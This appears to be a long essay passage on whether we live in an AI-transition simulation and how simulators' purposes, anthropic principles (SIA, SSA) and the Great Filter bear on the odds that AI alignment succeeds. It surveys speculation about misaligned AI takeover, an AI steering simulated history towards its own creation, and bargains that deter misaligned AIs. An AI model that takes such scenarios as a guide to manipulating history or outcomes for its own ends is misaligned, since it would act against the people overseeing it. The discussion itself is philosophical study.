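Aliens near enough to interfere with us might have told us not to build a dangerous AI. None have, and Miller and Turchin think this is because a civilisation is worth simulating only when no aliens constrain what it builds. They think simulation also explains why we appear early in the history of the universe. An early AI takes up more space, so other AIs are more likely to meet it and will run more simulations of the early civilisations that might produce it.

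Neither explanation depends on what the simulator wants to do with the universe. An aligned successor would want to study the same early civilisations as a paperclip maximizer. The bargain with misaligned AIs requires a simulated AI to see the kind of sky a real one would, so if real skies look empty, simulated ones must too.

Someone running simulations for fun would have less reason than a researcher to leave out aliens, since many players would enjoy meeting them. So if we are in a simulation, the fact that we see no aliens is weak evidence that it was made for research rather than fun. It is also weak evidence that we are in a simulation at all, because unsimulated people would see no aliens either if intelligent life were rare.

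### Ordinary lives and a history without a plot

Miller and Turchin point out that history doesn't read like a good story, since its plotlines break off, and that pandemics and genocides go ahead with no "parental-control" safeguards. They think a simulator that collects data fits this better than one that entertains players or historians. They also think that if our world were a game, you would probably have a more exciting part in it, since most people who play games set in the past have spent more time as kings than as peasants. They say this doesn't apply to Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, so those two should have much less confidence in the theory.

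Another forum post, *Why I think we live in a "simulation"*, interprets the same history in the opposite way. It argues that our world looks as if somebody had optimised it for entertainment, citing larger-than-life public figures such as Donald Trump and Musk, and people whose names fit them too well, such as the champion eater Joey Chestnut.

Coincidences like these are hard to judge without knowing how many to expect. If one famous person in a thousand had a fitting name by luck, ten thousand famous people would include about ten, and we would remember those ten. Unfinished plotlines are hard to judge for the same reason, since nobody has estimated how many a world made for fun would contain. Whether our history looks plotted therefore depends largely on which parts of it you pick.

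The argument about kings and peasants also has a gap, because it shows only that you are probably not the player. If a game had one player and eight billion conscious extras, nearly everyone in it would still lead an ordinary life. So an ordinary life is evidence against games like Hanson's simulated party, where hardly anybody but the guest is conscious, but not against games with a whole planet of conscious people.

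Even if each of these features favours research over amusement, together they are weaker evidence than a long list suggests. Suppose ordinary lives, a plotless history and a hidden simulator each appear in every research simulation but in only one in nine of those run for amusement. If the features were independent, the three together would favour research by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But they probably have a common cause. The real past had all three, so a player who wants an authentic past gets them all at once. If one amusement simulation in nine is authentic and the others have none of the features, the three together favour research by only 9 to 1, the same as any one alone.

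Evidence that our world is a research simulation can affect the odds of an aligned simulator indirectly, by making games less likely. In the earlier example where only aligned successors ran games, the chance of an aligned simulator was 53%. Evidence that favours research over games by 9 to 1 would lower it to about 18%. No amount of such evidence could lower it below 10%, the value of q in that example, because aligned and misaligned researchers would both produce a history without a plot.

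### No sign of a simulator

Most of us believe that we live in an unsimulated world. Miller and Turchin argue that a simulator studying AI would want us to believe this, because most people in base reality believe it too and the belief affects what they build. A simulator who wanted entertainment would care much less. Miller and Turchin predict that glitches exist, since allowing some saves computing power, but that people whose work affects AI won't notice them. A friend at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, should therefore be more likely to notice a real glitch than a friend at OpenAI.

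One reader replied that dreams and video games take obvious shortcuts, while physicists have found none in our world. Another answered that a simulator could edit people's memories whenever it made a mistake. Such a simulator could hide almost anything, so we could learn very little about it from the lack of visible glitches.

The post has a related problem in its treatment of physics. It cites the complexity of quantum mechanics and biology as a sign that the simulator needs an accurate model. It then cites the simplicity of the underlying mathematics as a sign that the simulator wants an efficient one, and acknowledges that this conflicts with the previous point. If finding complex laws would make a theory more likely, finding simple laws must make it less likely, so the two can't both count in its favour.

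A more basic objection is that the lack of any sign of a simulator is evidence that there isn't one. The critic who made the point about curious readers also argues that an advanced civilisation could run many kinds of simulation containing intelligent people. Some of these people would have no history, and others could see the simulator, perhaps as a god. An unsimulated world has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang, as ours seems to. Only a narrow range of simulations would look like that, so he thinks Bostrom's argument depends on an unstated assumption that civilisations run mostly ancestor simulations.

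Seeing no signs of a simulation is evidence that you aren't in one, but you can still probably be simulated even if most simulations have obvious signs. Suppose that for every unsimulated civilisation there are ten simulations with no visible signs and a million with obvious ones, all with the same population. Before you look around, you should be almost certain that you are simulated. Seeing no signs rules out the million, which leaves ten simulated civilisations and one unsimulated one, so the chance that you are simulated is still 10 out of 11, or 91%. That chance depends only on how many simulations without signs there are for each unsimulated civilisation.

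His argument is stronger if you don't know whether anyone runs simulations. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to contain the civilisations just described or only one unsimulated civilisation. Under SSA, with all intelligent beings in your reference class, your chance of seeing no signs was about 1 in 91,000 if the simulations exist and 100% if they don't, so seeing none should make you nearly sure that there are no simulations. If your reference class includes only people who see no signs, the evidence doesn't favour either possibility, and the chance that you are simulated is about 45%. Under SIA, that chance is about 83%. The argument is therefore very strong if you accept SSA with a broad reference class, and much weaker otherwise.

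Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about possible programs. He expects that most programs able to generate a simulated person's experiences would make those experiences much poorer and more chaotic than ours. One could object that simulators would choose programs that produce rich, coherent experiences, but he asks how we could know that, or even know that simulators exist, since the computers might have formed through random fluctuations of matter.

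Schwarz's question is hard to answer if we have no idea who or what runs simulations. But a successor trying to learn what sort of AI a species builds would need to simulate people coherent enough to build one, so it might run one suitable program a billion times and never run the chaotic ones. His point therefore counts against our being simulated, but it doesn't help us tell an aligned simulator from a misaligned one that had the same use for us.

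Giving a simulation a coherent past may also be easier than it looks. Schwitzgebel notes that programmers could give simulated people memories of childhood travels and a belief in a huge planet with a long history, without simulating any of it. David Chalmers has argued that small or temporary simulations are unlikely because a complete one is simpler. Schwitzgebel replies that when we build simulations, small, brief worlds are easier to make than giant ones. If he is right, a simulation that began last week could look as old as our world does, and more kinds of simulation would lack visible signs than the critic supposes.

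A simulator that stays hidden might be slightly less likely to be aligned. An aligned successor that created people purely for their own good could introduce itself and offer help, and none has. But aligned successors also have purposes that require secrecy, such as testing new AIs. Resurrection may require secrecy too, since someone who learned she was in a resurrection simulation would no longer be living the life the simulators were trying to recover.

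## Would simulated transitions be typical of real ones?

Simulators have good reasons not to pick civilisations at random, and not to run each of them to the end. If they did both, and you knew that the alignment base rate, q, was 15% and that you were living in a transition simulation, it would be reasonable to put the chance that your own transition will go well at 15%. Since they may do neither, that chance could differ from q.

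### Why uncertain cases get more runs

A simulator might want to know q because it expects to meet other civilisations' AIs. It might start with a rough forecast for each of a hundred civilisations, in which eighty are clearly heading for misalignment, ten are clearly heading for alignment, and ten are equally likely to go either way. About five of those last ten will end aligned, which makes q about 15%.

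The simulator runs each of the ninety clear cases once, as a check, because running one again would almost always give the same result. It runs each uncertain case fifty times because the result can change from one run to the next. Of the 590 simulated transitions, 500 (about 85%) are then uncertain cases, and 260 (44%) end aligned, which is nearly three times the real share.

| Runs per uncertain case | Share of simulated transitions that are uncertain | Share that end aligned |
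|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 36% | 25% |
| 50 | 85% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

The simulator still gets the right answer because it knows how often it ran each case. It counts each uncertain run as a fiftieth of a run, so the 250 that end aligned count as five. Adding the ten clear successes gives 15 out of 100. But the people it simulates live in the uncorrected sample.

A satirical 2026 forum post, posing as a funding appeal from an invented research group called LIMBO, compares simulated people to a poker program that trains mostly on the hardest hands and so faces one crisis after another. The post jokingly concludes that anyone who wants to go on existing should keep the chance of doom as close to 50% as possible, so that the simulator stays interested.

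LIMBO measures that interest by the variance of the outcome, p × (1 - p), where p is the chance of doom. The variance is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when p is 90%. The usual rule is to divide a fixed number of runs in proportion to the square root of the variance, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A civilisation with only a 10% chance of alignment would therefore get 60% as many runs as one with an even chance. If base reality contained ten civilisations with a 10% chance for every one with an even chance, six out of seven of the simulated ones would still have a 10% chance.

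Under the same rule, the simulator would run uncertain cases fifty times as often as clear ones only if it were about 99.99% sure how each clear case would end. If it were 99% sure, it would run the uncertain cases only about five times as often, and around a quarter of simulated transitions would end aligned.

Extra detail can have the same effect as extra runs. Leake suggests that a superintelligence might need to simulate a scenario in more detail when the outcome is more uncertain. Suppose that rough models with nobody conscious in them are good enough for the ninety clear cases, and that the simulator runs only the ten uncertain ones in full. Everyone conscious in its simulations then lives in a civilisation whose outcome is uncertain, even if it runs each civilisation only once.

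### Uncertain about what?

Leake concluded from this that if a superintelligence is simulating us to predict its rivals, we should find that our odds of alignment are close to even, because cases with near-even odds take the most computation to settle.

A commenter replied that what counts as success at alignment depends on our values. A simulator with other values might see an AI that serves humans as one possible rival among many. Such a simulator could find us worth simulating even if our chance of success was close to zero, as long as it was very uncertain which misaligned AI we would build. Leake agreed with this.

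Suppose one civilisation has an even chance of building an aligned AI or a paperclip maximizer. Another could build any of fifty AIs with very different goals, each with a 2% chance, and only one of the fifty is aligned. A simulator that wants to know which AIs it will meet has more to learn from the second civilisation, so it would probably simulate that one more often.

The correction doesn't affect what Leake says about games. She expects a game to avoid giving its inhabitants overwhelmingly good or bad odds, since either would be dull, and perhaps to make the odds somewhat bad, since players enjoy a challenge. Players presumably do care whether the humans win.

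*Our Reality* claims that "saner species" appear in fewer simulations, which would make simulated transitions end with misaligned AI more often than real ones. Suppose q is still 15%, but fifteen of the hundred species are wise enough to build only aligned AI, while the other eighty-five always build a misaligned one. The simulator runs each wise species once and each of the others fifty times, to find out which misaligned AIs they might build. Only 15 of the 4,265 simulated transitions then end with aligned AI, or about 0.4%, compared with 44% in the earlier example.

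This claim is most plausible for repeated runs of a single species. If a species is sure to build an AI that shares its goals, one or two runs may be enough to learn those goals. But different wise species may have very different goals, so a simulator that hoped to trade with their AIs would have to sample many species.

### Histories that never happened

Simulators can also run transitions that never took place. Turchin and colleagues suggest that Earth may never have existed in base reality, and that a non-human intelligence may be simulating it to try out different starting conditions for evolution. Tomasik considers simulated worlds with miracles, or with physical laws that no unsimulated universe shares. He thinks the simulation argument still holds if such worlds exist, because most beings who believe they are in base reality could be simulated. But how AI transitions go for those beings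 may be a poor guide to how transitions go in base reality.

Suppose an aligned successor discovers the remains of a civilisation whose AI took over, and wants to know what would have prevented it. It runs a thousand variations, each with a different law, discovery or delay, and 400 of them end aligned. It can learn which changes help by comparing the runs. But the 40% is not an estimate of q, because the successor chose the variations for what it might learn from them, regardless of how often such changes really occur.

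Simulations run to study disasters would distort the sample in the other direction. Turchin and colleagues expect simulators who study global catastrophes to start from conditions that make a catastrophe likely. Their example is a nuclear arms race between two powers, run many times to see how often it ends in a war from which civilisation can't recover. People in such a simulation would live in a dangerous world even if most real civilisations were fairly safe.

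### Runs that stop before the end

A simulated transition may end before it reaches an outcome. Tomasik thinks most simulations are probably short, mainly because a simulator can run many short ones with the computing power that one long one needs. He also expects small errors to accumulate, so that a long run drifts further from the world it should match. The period just before a civilisation spreads through space is especially interesting, because so much of the later future depends on it. Many computer processes and companies are short-lived and a few last a long time, and he expects the same of simulations.

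He considers an exception in which simulators with unlimited computing power and a purely scientific interest might run whole universes from beginning to end and look at whichever parts they liked. He thinks that even then civilisations inside those universes would probably run short simulations of their own, and most copies of us would be in those.

Turchin and colleagues expect the simulation to end soon after the simulated civilisation builds superintelligent AI. They point out that a simulator who stopped it earlier would miss the most interesting data. They suggest that a benevolent AI might then merge with its creator, while an evil one would be switched off or punished. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will also end or reset if humans ensure they will never build superintelligent AI, and that it might end if they ensure they can build only a certain type. One commenter noted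 that if we paused AI development, the simulator would have to wait.

In their letter to the simulator, Miller and Turchin ask it to keep our world running, arguing that this would take very little computing power compared with what it has already used. That may be true, but once the simulator has its answer, it could use that computing power to start another run.

Stopping early also changes what most simulated people experience. Suppose the simulator runs each of the original hundred civilisations once, but ends each run as soon as it can tell what will happen. It needs three years for each clear case and thirty for each uncertain one. If the populations are the same size, the ninety clear cases contain 270 years of history and the ten uncertain ones contain 300. More than half of simulated life is then in the uncertain cases, which are only a tenth of the civilisations.

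### Simulators who interfere

We have assumed so far that the simulators choose which civilisations to run and when to stop, but don't intervene in between. Some purposes would require them to intervene. Leake thinks that an AI trying to make its own creation more likely might steer simulated history towards the kind of AI it wants, using events plausible enough that nobody inside would notice the steering.

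*Our Reality* suggests that recent progress in computing, AI and biotechnology looks artificially fast, perhaps because simulators want to reach the critical stage sooner and save computing power. If simulators do speed up progress, simulated civilisations have less time to solve alignment than real ones and presumably fail more often. Simulators who wanted reliable data would have to correct for this effect or avoid speeding up progress.

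Simulators might even choose the ending in advance. In a story from *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, a superintelligent adviser has to predict whether war or peace with some aliens would leave a president more satisfied. Any normal calculation would favour war. But the adviser realises that somebody could easily simulate its situation many times. If war ended badly in all those simulations, an adviser that thought it was probably simulated would predict that peace would satisfy the president more, even if it was in base reality.

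Somebody could do the same with AI transitions to influence people or AIs trying to predict how their own would end. If they added 5,900 runs, all rigged to end in alignment, to the 590 unrigged ones, about 95% of simulated transitions would go well, but q would still be 15%.

Interference could also make a failure less harmful than it would be in base reality. For example, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes a bargain in which the simulators stop any AI that starts to harm the humans.

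### From q to our own ending, and back

If simulators don't interfere, running uncertain cases more often changes how many people live in them, but it doesn't change the odds in any one run. Someone who knows that her civilisation could go either way, with even odds, should give it an even chance whether or not she is simulated, and whatever q is. (If the simulator might stop the run early, this is the chance that her transition would have gone well.)

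She needs q only if she can't tell what kind of civilisation she lives in. Suppose the future looks equally uncertain to people in all hundred civilisations of the first example. An unsimulated person should then estimate a 15% chance of a good outcome, and a simulated person 44%. If the simulator was mapping misaligned AIs and rarely simulated wise species, as in the later example, the simulated person's estimate should be 0.4%.

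We are probably closer to this second situation. People disagree widely about how our transition will end, but that doesn't show that the outcome is finely balanced. An observer with records of a million other transitions might see at once how ours would end.

Even if we somehow learned that our odds were 50-50, we might learn little about q. Suppose that either base reality has the original mix, with ten uncertain civilisations in a hundred, or all hundred could go either way and q is 50%. In both cases, the simulators run 590 transitions in total. If you are unsimulated, learning that your civilisation could go either way favours the second possibility by ten to one. If you are simulated, it favours the second by only about 1.2 to one, because 85% of simulated civilisations are uncertain even under the first.

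A clear case could be better evidence. In the mirror image of the original mix, eighty civilisations are clearly heading for alignment and ten for misalignment, so q is 85%. If we found that we were clearly heading for misalignment, that would favour the original mix over its mirror image by eight to one, whether or not we are simulated, as long as the simulator runs every clear case once.

If it also ran each clearly misaligned case fifty times, to see which AIs resulted, those cases would make up about 89% of its runs under the original mix and 46% under the mirror image. The same discovery would then favour the original mix by only about two to one.

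## Is being simulated evidence that alignment usually succeeds or usually fails?

Suppose you think q, the alignment base rate, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. You then learn that you live in a transition simulation, but nothing about how your own transition will go. SIA gives a hypothesis more weight the more people it puts in your situation, so under SIA this is evidence for whichever value of q produces more simulated people. SSA treats you as a random pick from a reference class, and under SSA the same information may be almost no evidence about q, or may be evidence for the other value.

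### Counting simulated people

Suppose each aligned successor runs ten transition simulations and each misaligned successor runs one. Suppose also that the number of successors doesn't depend on q, and that each simulation has as many people as a real transition. If q is 0.9, then 90 of every hundred successors are aligned, and the hundred run 910 simulations. If q is 0.1, only 10 are aligned, and the hundred run 190. If you start out thinking the two values are equally likely, SIA favours 0.9 by 910 to 190, which raises your credence in it from 50% to about 83%.

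If misaligned AIs run ten simulations each and aligned successors run one, the same calculation gives a 17% credence that alignment usually succeeds. If both run the same number, your credence stays at 50%. Only the ratio matters, so multiplying both numbers by a thousand gives the same result.

Nobody knows the rates, but under SIA you can replace each rate with its average over the values you consider possible, as long as your uncertainty about the rates is independent of q. If you have no idea which kind of successor simulates more, the averages are equal and you learn nothing about q.

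But remote possibilities can dominate an average. Suppose someone is sure that misaligned AIs run 10,000 simulations each. She is 99% sure that aligned successors run none, but leaves a 1% chance that they run a trillion each. Her average for aligned successors is then ten billion, so under SIA she should be 90% confident that q is 0.9. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make the general point that once you apply SIA, even a small probability of technology that allows arbitrarily vast amounts of computation can dominate everything else.

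The rates may also depend on q. In the bargain with misaligned AIs, for instance, aligned successors might run two simulations for every real takeover, and each misaligned AI might run one of its own. That makes three simulations for every misaligned successor, whatever q is. A hundred successors would then run 30 simulations if q is 0.9 and 270 if q is 0.1, so your credence that q is 0.9 falls to 10%, even though two thirds of simulated people have aligned simulators in both cases.

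### The same news under SSA

Under SSA, the share of your reference class that is simulated matters, not the number of simulated people. Here the class is everyone who lives shortly before or during an AI transition, simulated or not. With the original rates of ten and one, if q is 0.9, there are 9.1 simulated civilisations for every unsimulated one, so 90% of the class is simulated. If q is 0.1, 66% of the class is simulated. Learning that you are simulated therefore favours 0.9 by only 90 to 66, which raises your credence that q is 0.9 to 58%.

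If both kinds of successor ran a hundred times as many simulations, the simulated shares would be 99.9% and 99.5%, and your credence in 0.9 would be 50.1%. Learning that you were simulated would barely change your credence, because nearly everybody is simulated on either hypothesis. Learning that you were *not* simulated would lower your credence in 0.9 to about 17%, because unsimulated people make up a larger share of the class when there are fewer simulations.

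These figures leave out everyone who lives after a transition. Katja Grace's honours thesis, which she summarises in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, shows how much SSA depends on whether the reference class includes later people. If it includes us and similar people in the future, SSA raises the probability of some disaster between us and them. This is the *doomsday argument*, which holds that if humanity had a long and populous future, a randomly chosen human would be unlikely to live as early as we do.

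Suppose that every aligned successor leads to a civilisation with a million times as many people as live through a transition, while a misaligned AI leaves nobody in the reference class. If q is 0.9, about one member of the class in 99,000 lives in a transition simulation. If q is 0.1, about one in 53,000 does. If you started with equal credence in the two values, your credence in 0.9 falls to 35%, even though each aligned successor runs ten times as many simulations as each misaligned one.

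This happens because each aligned successor adds ten simulations and a million populations of later people to the class, whereas a misaligned AI adds only its simulation. As long as people in aligned futures far outnumber everyone else, raising r_A can bring your credence back towards 50% but not above it.

A future with a misaligned AI might still contain members of the reference class. The AI itself might be one, or it might create many other minds that are. If misaligned futures were as populous as aligned ones, the class would be about the same size on both hypotheses. The result would then depend on the number of simulated people, and SSA would give 83%, as SIA does.

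| Rule | r_A = 10, r_M = 1 | Equal rates of 1 | r_A = 1, r_M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| SSA, people around a transition only | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| SSA, with people in aligned futures added | 35% | 10% | 2% |
| SSA, with equally populous futures of both kinds added | 83% | 50% | 17% |

*Each figure is the credence in q = 0.9 after learning that you are in a transition simulation, starting from 50%.*

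Anyone who uses SSA therefore has to decide whether she might have been an AI that has replaced its makers. Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step. *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning should resist Bostrom's conclusion, and that its own reference classes are more robust than the one Bostrom uses.

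### Is the Great Filter ahead of us?

So far q has not affected the number of successors. But SIA also affects how many civilisations we should expect to reach our stage and how many to get past it, and these effects could matter more than anything about simulations.

The *Great Filter* is whatever makes it very rare for a star to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The sky looks empty, so there must be such a filter. It might be early, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or late, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail. *SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) argues that SIA makes a late filter much more likely.

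Her example has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. Three worlds are equally likely. They differ in where the filter is, but in each of them one planet reaches the last stage. If the filter is before the first stage, only one planet reaches any stage. If it is just before our stage, three planets reach the first stage but only one reaches ours. If it is just after our stage, all three reach ours. SIA weights the worlds by the number of planets at our stage, which is 1, 1 and 3, so it raises the probability of a filter ahead of us from a third to 60%. *SIA doomsday* points out that with a realistic number of planets, the 3 would become an enormous number and we could be almost certain that the filter is ahead.

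One early supporter of the argument later withdrew that support in *SIA won't doom you*, because the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and any estimate of the filter should use that. For example, Shulman and Bostrom point out that if intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations, but fewer would have taken 4.5 billion years to appear, as ours did. This limits how easy our past can look under SIA, but a late filter remains quite possible.

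Even if civilisations like ours usually fail, AI takeover is usually a poor candidate for the filter. Grace explains in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that an AI which escapes its makers and uses the reachable universe for its own goals has passed the entire filter. If such AIs were common, we would expect to see the results, or not to exist because one had already used our planet. The empty sky is therefore evidence that AIs that spread through space are rare, whether friendly or unfriendly. SIA strengthens this evidence a great deal. If we are about to build an AI like that, we must be roughly the first civilisation in our part of the universe to do so, and SIA gives more weight to hypotheses on which many civilisations are in our position.

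*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") argues that the more confident you are that the filter is ahead of us, the less you should think that AI takeover is the main danger. So if you are sure that AI takeover is the main danger, you should think most of the filter is behind us.

A reader objected that we might not see such an AI coming. If its probes travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light, they would cross the galaxy only about a hundred years behind the first light from their launch. Any civilisation that still saw an empty sky would be one the probes hadn't reached. The reply was that if this happened often, AIs would have taken most of the available planets long ago, so nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier in the universe's history than we do.

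A better objection is that some AIs might never expand into space, or might not last. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses two such proposals. Garrett suggests that AI may destroy or destabilise civilisations before they settle more than one planet. Popov suggests that AI would make a civilisation's decisions more rational and discourage it from expanding through the galaxy for prestige or romance. The paper replies that what is rational depends on your goals. Popov may well be right about prestige, but an AI that could use more energy or raw material would still have a reason to expand.

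Carl Shulman has used illustrative figures to show how much of Grace's conclusion comes from the fact that we see no aliens and how much comes from SIA. His figures assume we are not in a simulation.

| Possibility | Starting credence | After seeing an empty sky | After applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
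| Intelligence is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | About 0% |

What we see in the sky hardly changes, by itself, the probability that civilisations usually destroy themselves. It rules out the first possibility, whose 20% is divided among the other three in proportion to their probabilities. SIA then nearly eliminates the possibility that intelligence is rare, because so few people would be in our position if it were. This raises the probability that civilisations usually destroy themselves from about one in sixteen to one in two.

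Even a probability of one half would tell us little about q, because a civilisation that destroys itself and leaves nothing behind doesn't count towards q. A successor that stays on its home planet does count. If misaligned AIs usually stayed on their home planet and aligned successors usually spread, a sky that looked empty despite containing many civilisations would suggest that misalignment was common. The same sky would suggest that alignment was common if aligned successors were the ones that usually stayed.

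### Simulations change the count

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, reply that Grace's argument leaves out most of the people SIA should count. Xu wrote the post from interviews with Shulman. It divides the filter into the probability that a star produces a civilisation at our stage and the probability that such a civilisation goes on to spread between galaxies. The empty sky suggests that the product of the two is tiny.

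Say the product is 10^-10, and that every power of ten between 10^-10 and 1 is equally likely for the chance of reaching our stage. SIA makes each power of ten about ten times as likely as the one below it. After the update, there is a 90% chance that at least one star in ten produces a civilisation like ours, in which case fewer than one civilisation in a billion ever spreads. (Xu and Shulman add that the true update would stop short of this, because civilisations that common would be close enough for us to notice.)

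An example from Olson and Ord shows how odd it can be to use SIA to settle an engineering question by counting people. After hearing two equally convincing lectures, you can't decide whether an ambitious civilisation could expand at 90% of the speed of light or only 10%. Under SIA, you should be 99.9% sure of the lower speed, because slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage.

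Xu and Shulman don't dispute this way of counting. They apply it to simulations:

1. Grace's argument assumes that people at our stage live only on planets that have produced a civilisation but not yet sent one out into space. A mature civilisation could also simulate such people.
2. It could simulate far more of them than planets could ever support. Suppose that, per galaxy, it creates a trillion times as many people in our apparent position as there would be if young civilisations were common and always failed. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over universal failure by a trillion to one, other things being equal.
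3. The number of simulated people depends on how much matter and energy civilisations have claimed. SIA therefore favours worlds in which they claim nearly all of it.
4. This doesn't take many civilisations. Expansion is fast compared with the time a civilisation takes to evolve, so roughly one for each region that a single civilisation could reach is enough.
5. Any further civilisations would only divide up the same resources. SIA therefore has little preference between a world where civilisations are rare but usually spread and one where they are common but almost always fail.

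Suppose a region runs a trillion transition simulations once it is fully colonised. In one world, a single civilisation arises there and spreads. In a second, a million arise and only one spreads. In a third, a million arise and all fail. If we count only unsimulated civilisations, SIA favours each of the worlds with a million over the world with one by a million to one, which is Grace's result. If we also count simulated civilisations, the first two worlds each have about a trillion at our stage, while the third still has only a million. SIA then all but rules out the third world but gives almost equal weight to the first two, even though the first has no late filter and the second has one that stops 999,999 civilisations in a million.

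If we are simulated, what we see in the sky is also much weaker evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument for a late filter assumes our old, empty galaxy accurately reflects base reality, which it may not in a simulation. They think this arguably makes Grace's point about AI irrelevant too. SIA then favours advanced AI being feasible, because advanced AI would make it easier to simulate enormous numbers of people.

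Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* supports this with a more detailed model of civilisations that expand through space. It reports that SIA does not imply doom when the model includes simulated people like us. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls the tension between SIA and the silent sky an "SIA-fueled version of the Fermi paradox", but does not use simulations to resolve it. It proposes that some destructive artificial "infection" may explain the silence, though it acknowledges that other mechanisms could too.

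Xu and Shulman's conclusion is about unsimulated civilisations in general, given that we are not one of them. A reader of their post distinguished it from two claims that are easy to confuse with it. First, if we *assume* that we are unsimulated, the simulated people drop out of the count and Grace's argument works as before, so we should expect a large filter ahead. Second, if we are simulated, the simulators will probably end the run before our civilisation reaches the stars, which the reader saw as one way for the doomsday argument to come true.

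### Whose expansion is it?

Xu and Shulman say that SIA points to a simulation run by "an intergalactic human civilization". But in their model, a paperclip maximizer that fills its region and runs simulations counts as expansion just as an aligned successor does.

If the model did distinguish between aligned and misaligned successors, SIA could barely shift your credences about the filter and still strongly shift your credences about q, the share of all colonised space that aligned successors hold. This is because adding civilisations to a full region creates no new resources, but changing who owns the resources can change what they are used for. Suppose aligned successors devote ten times as large a fraction of their resources to transition simulations as misaligned AIs do. The numbers of simulations for q = 0.9 and q = 0.1 are again in the ratio 9.1 to 1.9, and your credence in q = 0.9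 is again 83%. If misaligned AIs devote the larger fraction instead, it is 17%.

The ratio of *average* shares is hard to guess, because successors with very unusual goals could determine it. An AI that simulates transitions only to learn about its rivals will stop once it has learned enough. But a misaligned AI can have almost any goal, and a few might want to simulate our period for its own sake. If one misaligned AI in a billion did, and devoted all its resources to this, the average share for misaligned AIs would be at least 10^-9, even if the others devoted nothing. Some aligned successors could also be extreme, such as a civilisation that loves its ancestors' century above everything else. But its members would need some of the resources to live on, and they would probably have more misgivings about the suffering in the simulations.

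SIA favours whoever would fill space with people like us, and there is no good estimate of who that would be. So the fact that SIA favours expansion doesn't by itself mean that it favours aligned simulators.

### Deciding without an answer

Xu and Shulman set out what follows from SIA but don't endorse it. They would prefer something closer to the theory Armstrong proposes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for these problems. He asks instead what someone should do, given the ordinary probabilities, what she values, and the fact that identical people in identical situations will make the same choice.

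Armstrong's main example is Sleeping Beauty, a standard puzzle. A researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and in the tails case a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, her credence in heads should be one half under SSA and one third under SIA. Armstrong has the researcher offer her, at each waking, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she should pay for it.

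If she cares about the total that all her wakings earn, tails counts double, because she buys two coupons. At a price of x pounds she gains 2 × (1 - x) on tails and loses x on heads, so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average per waking, she gains 1 - x on tails and loses x on heads, so she should buy only below 50p. The first choice looks like SIA and the second like SSA, but the difference comes only from her values, since she gives heads and tails a probability of one half in both cases.

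The same method works for q. Suppose everyone in a transition simulation can buy a coupon that pays £1 if q is 0.9, and all of them will decide alike. The rates are again ten and one, and the two values of q are equally likely. Someone who wants to maximize the buyers' total gain should pay up to 83p, because there are 9.1 groups of buyers if q is 0.9 for every 1.9 if q has the other value. Someone who cares about the average gain among everyone who lives around a transition should pay up to 58p. If her average also includes everyone in populous aligned futures, she should pay at most 35p.

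These are the figures in the first column of the earlier table, so choosing whose welfare to average over now plays the role that choosing a reference class played there. Armstrong draws the same parallel. The more outsiders Sleeping Beauty includes in her average, the closer her price gets to two thirds of a pound, just as enlarging the reference class can make SSA give the same answers as SIA. He also finds that a selfish person could reach either answer, depending on what she counts as herself.

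*Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory* gives Grace's argument the same treatment. The filter is equally likely to be early or late. If it is late, there are Ω civilisations like yours, and each has a probability p of being destroyed. Each can pay a cost C to be safe, and its survival is worth B. If the filter is early, yours is the only civilisation and the payment is wasted. Someone who cares only about her own civilisation should pay if C is less than Bp / 2. Someone who cares about all of them equally, and knows that they will all choose as she does, should pay if

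C < B × p × Ω / (Ω + 1)

With 99 civilisations, she acts as if she were 99% sure that the filter is late, though she still thinks the chance is 50%. Her own civilisation is in no more danger than before, but she is willing to give up more because, if the danger is real, her decision protects 99 civilisations instead of one. A later post, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, finds that people who care about average welfare will also act in some ways as if doom were more likely.

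So the numbers are still large under the theory. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* calculates that anyone who accepts SIA should expect other civilisations to have colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time ours arrives. It adds that even if you reject SIA, most decision theories that take account of people who will choose as you do have the same practical implications.

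Decisions about AI, though, should also depend on how much each choice can affect. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment may have copies in many simulations as well as in base reality, and they will all decide as she does. If the simulations end soon after the transition, the simulated copies can affect only a few years of life on one planet, while the unsimulated one may affect the future of many galaxies. If there are a million simulated copies for each unsimulated one, but the unsimulated one can do a trillion times as much good, she should choose almost entirely for the sake of what happens in base reality. There is one real transition for each successor whether q is 0.9 or 0.1, so the number of simulations gives her no reason to favour either, and she should plan as if the two values were still equally likely.

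## Can simulated people know anything about the world outside?

The calculations so far assume that AI transitions happen in base reality and are roughly like the one we seem to be living through. We got that idea from our own world, where we have watched people build computers, train AI systems, and argue about whether those systems will do what their makers want. If we are simulated, all of this happened inside a computer program, and none of us has seen the world outside it.

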